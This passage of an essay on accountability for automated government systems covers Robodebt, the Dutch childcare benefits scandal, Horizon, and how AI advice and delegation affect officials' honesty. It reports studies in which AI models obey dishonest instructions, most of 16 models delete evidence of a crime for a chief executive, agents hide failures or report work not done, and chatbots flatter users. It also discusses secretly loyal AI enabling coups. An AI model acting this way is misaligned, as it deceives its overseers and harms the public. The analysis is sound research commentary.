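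A court case ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. A Royal Commission then took evidence in public and in 2023 called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*.

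The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. The court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) proposed setting aside A$403.55 million of that for claims. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be around A$3,200. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

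Few individuals faced serious consequences. A public service inquiry found that twelve officials had broken the code of conduct, including two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports that the inquiry named the two, but they could not be punished because they had already left. The NACC found in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because criminal courts cannot use key admissions from the investigation and the other evidence was too weak. Compelling officials to answer may therefore make it harder to punish them afterward.

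The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterward whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a predictive model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that those officials got no information about why the model had given a family a high score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch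 national.

The model was used only to select whom to check, and people's decisions caused most of the harm. If a parent had missed a signature or a small contribution, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It read the law as requiring this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Some cases did not involve the model at all. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of around 300 families because they used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven.

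The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of those families in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. By then the families' lawyer, two members of parliament, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had made much of the story public. That December a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority and ministers.

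From 2021 the government paid at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim. By 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and formed another government. Prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another from public money.

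### Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the Post Office, a British state-owned company. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. Errors in it made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the difference. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of them of stealing. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing those cases.

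Subpostmasters were almost literally a moral crumple zone, because they were closest to the system but could not see its internal records. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that nobody else had reported such a problem. This crumple zone formed without publicity, one branch at a time, because subpostmasters were liable for any shortfall, whereas Elish expects crumple zones to follow well-publicized accidents.

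Fujitsu staff knew of bugs in the system and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 the Post Office's barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not show that advice to people appealing their convictions until 2020.

*Computer Weekly* published the first accounts from subpostmasters in 2009. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won in the High Court, which found that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous.

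The 555 had settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the claim. The government later opened further schemes, which had paid out more than £1 billion by the middle of 2025. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers. In 2026 a parliamentary committee was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims in one scheme and Fujitsu to make an interim payment. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost a royal honor. Police have investigated staff at both companies, but said in 2025 that they did not expect charging decisions before the public inquiry's final report.

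### What faulty systems can and can't show

In all three cases, identifiable people knew of the problem years before the public did, so these were not the responsibility gaps that philosophers worry about. The blame went first to welfare recipients, parents and subpostmasters, who had the least power over the systems, and later mostly to institutions, which paid with taxpayers' money. Elish's account fits the first stage of Horizon, and Davies's fits Robodebt. The Dutch case is harder to place because much of the harm came from a legal rule that officials, ministers and judges all knew about and applied.

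The cases are weaker evidence about AI that outperforms people, because there is no good evidence that any of these systems did its job better than a trained person would have. Robodebt used arithmetic that a clerk could have checked on paper, Horizon got its sums wrong, and the Dutch model sorted files for officials to look at. The institutions that defended these systems were therefore defending something that didn't deserve it, and the cases don't show what would happen with a system that mostly did.

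Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Sixty percent of the people it wrongs complain, as do 2 percent of the people it treats correctly.

| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People wronged | 5,000 | 100 |
| Justified complaints | 3,000 | 60 |
| Mistaken complaints | 1,900 | 1,998 |
| Share of complaints that are justified | 61% | 3% |

An official who dismisses every complaint about the weaker system is usually wrong, and somebody will probably notice. If she does the same with the better system, she is right 97 percent of the time. Even a diligent, honest official could then conclude that people who complain are generally mistaken, and see the 60 who are right as unlucky exceptions. Managers at the Post Office said much the same about subpostmasters, and with a system this accurate they would have been right about nearly everyone who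 complained.

The better system does less harm, and that matters more than how easily anyone can assign blame for the harm that remains. But it makes blame harder to place, and the medical lawsuit experiment suggests that it could also distort who gets blamed. Officials are already easier to blame for overriding a system than for deferring to it, as in the flood example, and a system's good record could widen the difference. The official would then become a crumple zone who takes the blame when she overrides, and part of a sink in which no one takes it when she defers. The survey experiments about judges found no such pattern, so this risk is plausible but not established.

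A system may also seem more reliable than it is because, as an essay on AIhub argues, people quietly correct its mistakes. Many subpostmasters covered false shortfalls with their own savings, so the books balanced and Horizon looked accurate. An agency that measures errors by counting successful appeals will also overestimate its system's accuracy, because it will miss errors affecting claimants who give up.

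When errors are rare, an agency can investigate them properly. Air crashes, for example, are very rare, and official investigators work out in detail what caused most of them. The agency in the example could not look closely at 4,900 complaints, but it might manage about 2,000, especially if it sorted them first. If all 100 errors fell on a group of 1,000 shift workers, that group would send in about 78 complaints instead of the usual 20 or so. It would be fair to blame an official who saw that total and did nothing.

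But someone has to be able to see how many complaints there are in total. Subpostmasters were told they were the only ones reporting problems, Robodebt's tribunal rulings stayed unpublished, and Palmen's memo sat in a file. A more accurate system would make it easier to keep complaints apart, because each one would look less believable by itself. There is therefore a good case for sending copies of complaints to an ombudsman or another body with no stake in the system's reputation.

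## Whether AI amplifies the character of the people who use it

Robodebt kept running partly because senior officials misled colleagues who might have stopped it. A common view is that AI will make officials like that more dangerous and make conscientious ones more useful, without changing what either group wants. If so, the best protection against misuse of AI in government is to put honest people in charge of it.

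### The amplification thesis

The argument is older than today's AI. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, made it in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) to explain why Internet centers in poor villages had done so little for health or incomes. He argued that technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do. Donors had expected a computer to add some benefit wherever they installed one, but the few centers that did well nearly always had a capable person who cared about the outcome. Toyama wrote that "no amount of technology will turn things around" where bureaucrats are corrupt.

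Toyama expected technology to widen the gaps between people. The rich can afford more of it, and capable people get more out of the same equipment. A university researcher with a day and an Internet connection would raise far more money for charity than a poor farmer with the same. People also differ in what they want to use technology for. Toyama built on the work of Philip Agre, who had argued that the Internet changes nothing in politics by itself but can amplify forces already at work. In a later book, *Geek Heresy*, Toyama called this idea the "Law of Amplification" and compared technology to a lever. Newport quotes the passage in *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do*.

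Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, applied the idea to elections in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024). He argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike to pursue the goals they always had. A foreign intelligence service whose staff write poor English can produce fluent disinformation, and a candidate with little money can make advertisements and compete with a rich incumbent. Persily and Toyama agree that technology serves the aims people already have, but the second example doesn't fit Toyama's version well, because the weaker side gains most.

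Business schools teach that AI amplifies leaders' strengths and weaknesses. Singapore Management University's *Leadership × AI* (2026) calls AI a magnifying glass for whatever a leader already brings, such as clarity or confusion, and warns that AI will reveal a gap in leadership and then widen it. The article offers no evidence and ends by advertising the university's leadership courses.

A made-up example helps distinguish the amplification thesis from competing views. Suppose one official's work does 4 units of good a year, and a corrupt colleague's does 2 units of harm.

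| What AI does | Honest official (+4 without AI) | Corrupt official (−2 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the effect of each person's aims | +8 | −4 |
| Makes wrongdoing feel distant, so both do more of it | +1 | −5 |
| Doubles the effect but refuses to help with wrongdoing | +8 | −2 |
| Gives both the same competent advice | +3 | +1 |

If AI only amplifies character, the gap between the two officials grows and neither changes direction. It would count against the thesis if AI narrowed the differences between people, or if it pushed people of similar character in the same direction and that direction depended on the tool's design.

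A defender of the thesis can always answer that the tool brought out intentions people already had. Toyama allows for this when he discusses how guns might magnify hurtful intent that would otherwise stay muted. But if "character" includes every impulse that a tool might bring out, the thesis fits any result, and nobody can use it to choose a leader.

### How the controls change honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the most direct test. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report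 for them.

Of the people who reported their own rolls, 95 percent were honest. A second group wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, and about 75 percent of them were honest. A third group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. About half chose the accurate set. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

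In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people don't like to think of themselves as cheats, and someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to spell out a lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found, without expecting it, that honesty fell among people who had to write the false rules themselves.

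The 15 percent figure is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven positions was honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest 14 percent of the time. Someone who moved it one notch from the honest position also counted as a partial cheat. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported totals instead of these categories. People could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, so it is hard to know whether they would behave the same way with a career at stake.

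These results count against the view that AI only amplifies the character of its users. The controls were assigned at random, so the four groups should have contained about the same mix of honest and dishonest people. If AI only amplified character, the few cheats would have gained more and everyone else would have stayed honest. Instead, many people who would have reported their own rolls truthfully asked a program for something other than the truth. They may all have had some taste for easy money, but whether they acted on it depended on the person who designed the controls.

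Government software often has controls like the dial. A director who would never tell a caseworker to refuse an eligible applicant might still set a benefits system to "minimize overpayments" and not ask how the system does it.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which group members pay into a common fund and risk losing their money if the fund falls short. People cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. The paper also cites work by Alain Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. That preference is closer to what we would expect if AI amplifies character, because the people most inclined to cheat would seek it out.

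### How often people and AI obey dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then replaced the dials and rules with plain language. They had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for an AI model. The writers said that about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for reporting what the writer had wanted.

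In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare that income for a 35 percent tax, which would go to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent.

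This part of the research supports the amplification thesis. A dishonest instruction has more effect when it is given to a machine, because a human agent might have refused it. The human agents in the research, however, were strangers doing an online task. A civil servant has more to lose by refusing a superior, but can also appeal to professional rules and colleagues.

The researchers tried to make the models refuse. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity mostly stopped GPT-4, the oldest of the four, from lying about die rolls, but the others usually still complied. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. A user who wants to cheat won't add that ban, so someone else would have to foresee the particular kind of cheating and insert it.

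In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A minister choosing between suppliers might be tempted in the same way.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 with a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank and was told to protect the bank's profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee discovered fraud, went to confront the chief executive in the basement, then wrote to a colleague that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive told the model that he had permanently dealt with a reckless employee and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

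Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. Twelve deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, including seven that did so every time. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. This is only one scenario, and companies have since released better models, so the results are weak evidence about any system an agency would buy now. But they do show that models released within a year or so of each other can differ completely, so a leader who is free to choose a model needs to find only one that obeys.

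Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time in Rivasseau's test, though it had followed nearly every instruction to lie about die rolls. The models also complied less often in the tax task than in the die-roll task, possibly because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. Refusal therefore seems to depend on how obvious the wrongdoing is. Much corruption in office, such as slightly altering a figure in a tender, is less obvious than violence in a basement.

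AI agents can also mislead honest users. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with obstacles, such as a broken tool or a missing file. Nobody told the agents to lie, but agents of every kind concealed failures or reported work they had not done. An honest minister who repeats such a report to parliament misleads it unintentionally, so in this case AI does not amplify the minister's honesty.

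### Advice that takes the user's side

Most officials who use AI probably ask it for advice more often than they give it a task, and the models they consult tend to flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models' answers with people's answers to the same requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

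The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one that did not flatter. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behavior. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering AI mentioned the other person, or that person's point of view, less often.

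Warning people about AI flattery may not help much. In one of the *Science* experiments, people who thought the flattering reply came from an AI were affected about as much as those who thought a person had written it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering AI without reducing its effect on them.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean, which would be a form of amplification, and found the opposite. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and which policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and the others decided without one.

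The AI offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, AI users who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no AI. The effect did not clearly differ between moral and other decisions. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI would push people apart. The most likely explanation for the result is that even slanted advice contained useful facts and some opposing arguments, and that users discounted the flattery.

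The two studies are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with AI that did not flatter, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI. Advice made worse by flattery may still be better than no advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering, it brought people together less but did not drive them apart.

The experiment on personal conflicts is probably more relevant to public accountability than the one in which people divided an imaginary portfolio, because an official deciding whether to admit a mistake has a reputation to defend, much like someone reliving a quarrel. A minister who asks a flattering system whether the department was really at fault may then be more inclined to fight the Ombudsman.

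Evidence on whether AI narrows differences in ability is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised customer-service workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, and that the less experienced and less skilled gained the most. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, those who had been doing well improved and those who had been struggling did worse, much as Toyama would expect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite one study in which AI agents acting for people reduced the differences between their users and another in which the agents increased them.

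Competent advice mostly helps people who want to do the job well. A corrupt official already knows that bribery is wrong, so if AI advice narrows the differences between officials, it is likely to narrow differences in competence more than differences in integrity.

### Whether moral skill needs practice

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that using machines can change people's character, which the amplification thesis treats as something they bring to the machine. Her paper *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by acting justly. This takes good intentions as well as skill in noticing what matters in a situation and judging how to respond. People acquire that skill by facing many situations and living with the results. If machines handle those situations for them, people may lose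 the skill or never develop it, as some machinists did when factories automated their work.

A caseworker who spends years hearing claimants explain missed appointments gets better at distinguishing excuses from real emergencies and at refusing people face to face. Her successor, who only approves a system's letters, gets little practice at either. If the successor later becomes the director, she will choose the system's aims without having learned how refusals affect people. The thesis that AI amplifies its users' character would then fail over time, because that character would have changed.

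Vallor doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. She allows that technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it to do so. An AI system that argued against a manager's plan to cut off late applicants would give the manager more practice in these skills than a deferential staff does.

There is much less evidence for moral deskilling than for the loss of technical skill, as when doctors found fewer growths after their clinics began using AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is consistent with Vallor's worry, since people who find others more tiresome after talking to a flattering machine may seek less of the moral practice she has in mind. People can also learn the wrong lessons from practice. The Dutch officials who demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits had plenty of experience with families, but it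 doesn't seem to have made them more merciful.

### Leaders who no longer need staff

Leaders of bad character have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, had also been secretly helping reporters with the story.

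In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on people who want to seize power. These people need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group or even one person might no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and his coauthors are most concerned about leaders replacing staff with AI loyal to them personally, developers building secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

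They are writing about coups and AI more capable than today's, but the reasoning also applies to smaller abuses. Suppose a minister needs 20 officials to help steer contracts to a friend. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that none of them does is about 36 percent. If AI does the work of 17 of them, the minister needs only three officials, and the chance that none of them refuses or tells a journalist rises to about 86 percent.

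Real officials influence one another. One resignation can encourage others, and an office can settle into a habit of ignoring misconduct. Decisions are far more closely correlated among 17 copies of one AI model, which will tend to make the same choice. If the model was trained to refuse such orders reliably, it is a better check on the minister than 17 nervous civil servants. Otherwise there is no check, and the people who trained the model determined this before the minister took office.

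Human subordinates were not a dependable check either. Lawyers warned about Robodebt and a legal adviser warned about the Dutch benefits cases, but the harm continued for years in both agencies. Subordinates also commit wrongdoing themselves. Replacing a clerk who sells permits with software could reduce everyday bribery, but it would also remove someone who might have exposed a minister's misconduct. The integrity of the remaining officials matters more when fewer people are involved.

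### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI takes over officials' work, it could also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break at least the most important laws, including criminal and constitutional ones, whoever gives the order. An agent could have these legal duties without being a legal person with rights. They think the case is strongest in government, where they would make obeying the law a condition for using AI agents.

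Such agents would restore part of what Richardson and Ruckelshaus did, but the proposal has several difficulties.

The law is often unclear in the cases that matter most. Government lawyers had said that Robodebt's method might be unlawful, and no court settled the question until 2019. An AI agent that refused every order of doubtful legality would block much ordinary government work, but if it refused only clearly unlawful orders, it would have sent the Robodebt notices. Agents could refer doubtful orders to an independent legal office, but someone would have to staff it and decide which orders count as doubtful.

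Following the law is also a narrower standard than integrity, because a harsh policy can be legal. The highest Dutch administrative court agreed for years that the tax authority had to reclaim entire benefits over small mistakes, so an AI agent that followed the law would have reclaimed them. A human official could have found the policy cruel and leaked it.

An AI agent can judge a request only from the information it has, so a leader could deceive it by describing a political opponent as a terrorist suspect, or by dividing an illegal plan into 20 tasks that each look innocent. Officials can be deceived in the same ways, but they also talk to one another at lunch and read the newspaper, which can help them notice.

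Finally, a government that controls an AI agent can get around its ethical constraints by retraining the model or downloading another one, so the rule needs an enforcer whom the leader can't dismiss. A leader with a loyal majority could still change the law, but would at least have to do so in public, where voters and courts can respond.

Refusing is also different from reporting. When Richardson resigned, the public learned that something was wrong, but an agent that quietly refuses leaves the minister free to try another supplier. Letting agents alert an inspector would solve this problem, but it would also produce false alarms and give every government office a machine that might report on its staff.

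### Choosing leaders and designing checks

The evidence partly supports the claim that AI amplifies the character of its users. AI lets people with bad aims do more because it obeys them more readily than other people do, and they may soon need far fewer subordinates. Voters and appointing bodies therefore have good reason to care more about a candidate's integrity than they did when officials relied on a department full of people who could refuse to carry out their orders.

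But choosing people of good character protects less than the thesis suggests. Integrity is hard to observe because it includes what officials do when nobody would notice. A good record is also weaker evidence when the tools change. Someone who behaved well for 20 years while giving orders in plain words has not been tested with a dial that sets how accurate the machine should be. In the die-roll experiments, about 25 percent of plain-language instructions asked for some cheating, while about 85 percent of people given the dial set it below full accuracy. An honest leader can also be misled by an agent that hides its failures, or talked out of an apology by one that flatters.

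In 1741 the philosopher David Hume wrote that people designing a constitution should assume every man to be a knave. He meant that the constitution should work even if everyone were a knave, not that everyone was. The experiments suggest another reason to follow his advice, which is that ordinary people cheat more under some controls than others, so an agency can't sort its staff into knaves and honest people in advance.

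Some of the remedies involve software design. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions, and making it easy not to delegate. Three-quarters of their participants said afterward that they would rather do the task themselves. In a benefits agency, the software could require the director to write down what should happen to a doubtful claim, instead of offering a setting for overpayments. About a quarter of participants still cheated when they had to write explicit rules, but written rules leave evidence. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A log of instructions that the director can't delete could therefore replace some of what a subordinate might have leaked.

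An agency could also keep people at the few steps where carrying out an order means using force or paying out money, such as an arrest or a large payment. They would need to know enough about the case to recognize an abuse, and they would need protection if they refused. This slows the work somewhat, and may make it less accurate if the AI is better at the task. It can be justified because these people can refuse the leader's orders, which is a different job from correcting the AI's errors.

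All of these checks need people to read the logs, test the models and hear from the official who refused. A leader who can replace those people can undo the checks, so they would need to answer to someone other than that leader.

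## Political leaders who take advice from AI, and Albania's AI minister

Politicians rarely say how they use AI. Two who did, in Sweden and South Korea, soon had to defend themselves.

### What Kristersson and Lee did

In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat at work. He said he used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

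An editorial in *Aftonbladet* accused Kristersson of falling for the tech oligarchs' "AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on chatbots for simple things could lead to overconfidence, and said that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Other critics raised security concerns. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea.

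President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea used a chatbot's answer to defend having the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. By custom they did not attend, but Lee had been calling for them to do so since January. On October 20, 2026, the chief of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended one. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his government. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that Lee responded the next day with a post headed "I asked Gemini". According to the answer he posted from Google's chatbot, keeping the chiefs out would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president.

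Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got the answer that it could. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee replied that he had already known the answer and had posted it to show that his critics were wrong about basic facts. His spokesman said the president had checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern.

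Gemini's answers do not really conflict. An agency can be legally under the president and still lose public trust when its chief attends his Cabinet meetings. Lee had asked mainly about his legal authority, while his critics worried mainly about trust. Lee had made his decision months earlier, so there is no sign that a chatbot made it for him.

### From the question to the defense

Suppose a prime minister has to decide whether to close schools during an epidemic, and she consults an AI system that predicts infections better than her scientists do. Responsibility can be lost at every stage, starting with the question. "How long should we close the schools?" assumes that they should close, so even an excellent answer will only give a number of weeks, and ministers will then argue about that number. If an aide wrote the prompt, the aide settled whether to close the schools, and nobody is likely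 to ask the aide why. Kristersson's habit of asking about the opposite course is a sensible precaution.

The advice also depends on which AI system is used, and sometimes no politician chooses the system. An IT department may sign the contract, or the supplier may update the model overnight. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation, and the models tended to recommend milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Newer models have replaced those seven, but the advice a leader gets may still reflect the supplier's leanings.

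In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* examined how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how two American presidents judged the Soviet Union's. The leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on evidence that fitted their beliefs, while their intelligence agencies paid more attention to military capabilities. The agencies were not always right, but they gave leaders a view that did not start from the leaders' own impressions. A chatbot that builds on the premises in a prompt may not provide such a view. The experiments on flattering advice suggest that this danger is real but not inevitable, because even slanted answers can contain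 useful objections.

Consulting other people is a weaker safeguard if they have all consulted the same AI system. Imagine a question with two possible answers and five advisers who each have a 70 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, and when all five agree they will be right nearly 99 percent of the time. If they all copy an AI system that is right 80 percent of the time, each adviser becomes more accurate, but the group is right only 80 percent of the time, and its unanimity gives the prime minister no further evidence that the answer is right.

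Asking the system to play the advisers may not help either. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts take part in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same roles. The models' discussions contained much less real disagreement than the experts' did.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, answered a journalist's questions about the Korean dispute. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), she argues that the more important someone's decisions are, the more that person needs to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well. Her answer focuses on the people around the leader who can object, rather than on the leader's state of mind, which nobody can inspect. In the school closure case, those people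 would include scientists who had made their own forecast before seeing the AI's, and an education minister free to say that the question was wrong.

The prime minister still has to decide how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent one death. If the system drafts a recommendation of three weeks and nobody changes it before the Cabinet meets, the trade-off in the draft becomes policy though no minister chose it. No authority has been formally transferred, but the result could be much the same. One test is whether she can say what would have changed her decision.

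Finally, she has to defend the decision. Lim (2026), in *Stop saying these things about AI*, argues that a chatbot's plausible answer cannot make a political decision legitimate or take on the accountability that comes with it. He points out that Korea has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars. Lee's office said he was only checking the law, which is a reasonable account of what he did. But if the law was so easy to check, Lee could have posted the relevant article of the act, which critics could not have dismissed as the product of a biased question. He later defended attendance in his own words, as part of his duty to supervise the government, which gave his opponents an argument to answer.

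### Human advisers and AI advisers

Britain's decision to invade Iraq shows how human advisers can contribute to accountability and how they can fall short. On March 7, 2003, the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, sent Prime Minister Tony Blair a long memo setting out doubts about whether an invasion would be legal without a further United Nations resolution. Ten days later he advised that it would be legal without one. The full Cabinet did not see the memo. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior Foreign Office lawyer, resigned because she thought the war was illegal. In 2010 a public inquiry questioned both Goldsmith and Wilmshurst.

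An AI adviser cannot resign as Wilmshurst did or testify as Goldsmith did. If an inquiry asked a chatbot why it had recommended war seven years earlier, it would get a newly written answer, probably from a different model.

AI advice could leave a much better record than human advice. Most of what human advisers tell leaders in private is never recorded, whereas a chat log preserves every word. If the supplier has kept the old model, an inquiry could ask it the leader's question again without the premise and see whether the answer changes. But a leader who uses a personal account can delete the logs.

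Human advisers don't always keep advice confidential, and Goldsmith's memo leaked in 2005. A chatbot has no motive to leak, but the company that runs it may hold the whole conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that chats with ChatGPT lack the legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and that a court could make the company produce them. Bryson also warns of espionage. Even harmless-looking questions can reveal what a government is planning, so the assurance that Kristersson entered nothing sensitive doesn't fully answer his critics. A government can reduce these risks by running a model on its own computers, but officials who control the computers could also erase the logs.

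Neither human nor AI advisers are fully independent. Goldsmith owed his post to the prime minister he was advising. An AI system has no career to protect, but people can change its advice without having to threaten or persuade it. Its supplier can change its behavior for every user at once, and a leader's staff can add standing instructions about what it should say.

### Disclosure, saved prompts and second opinions

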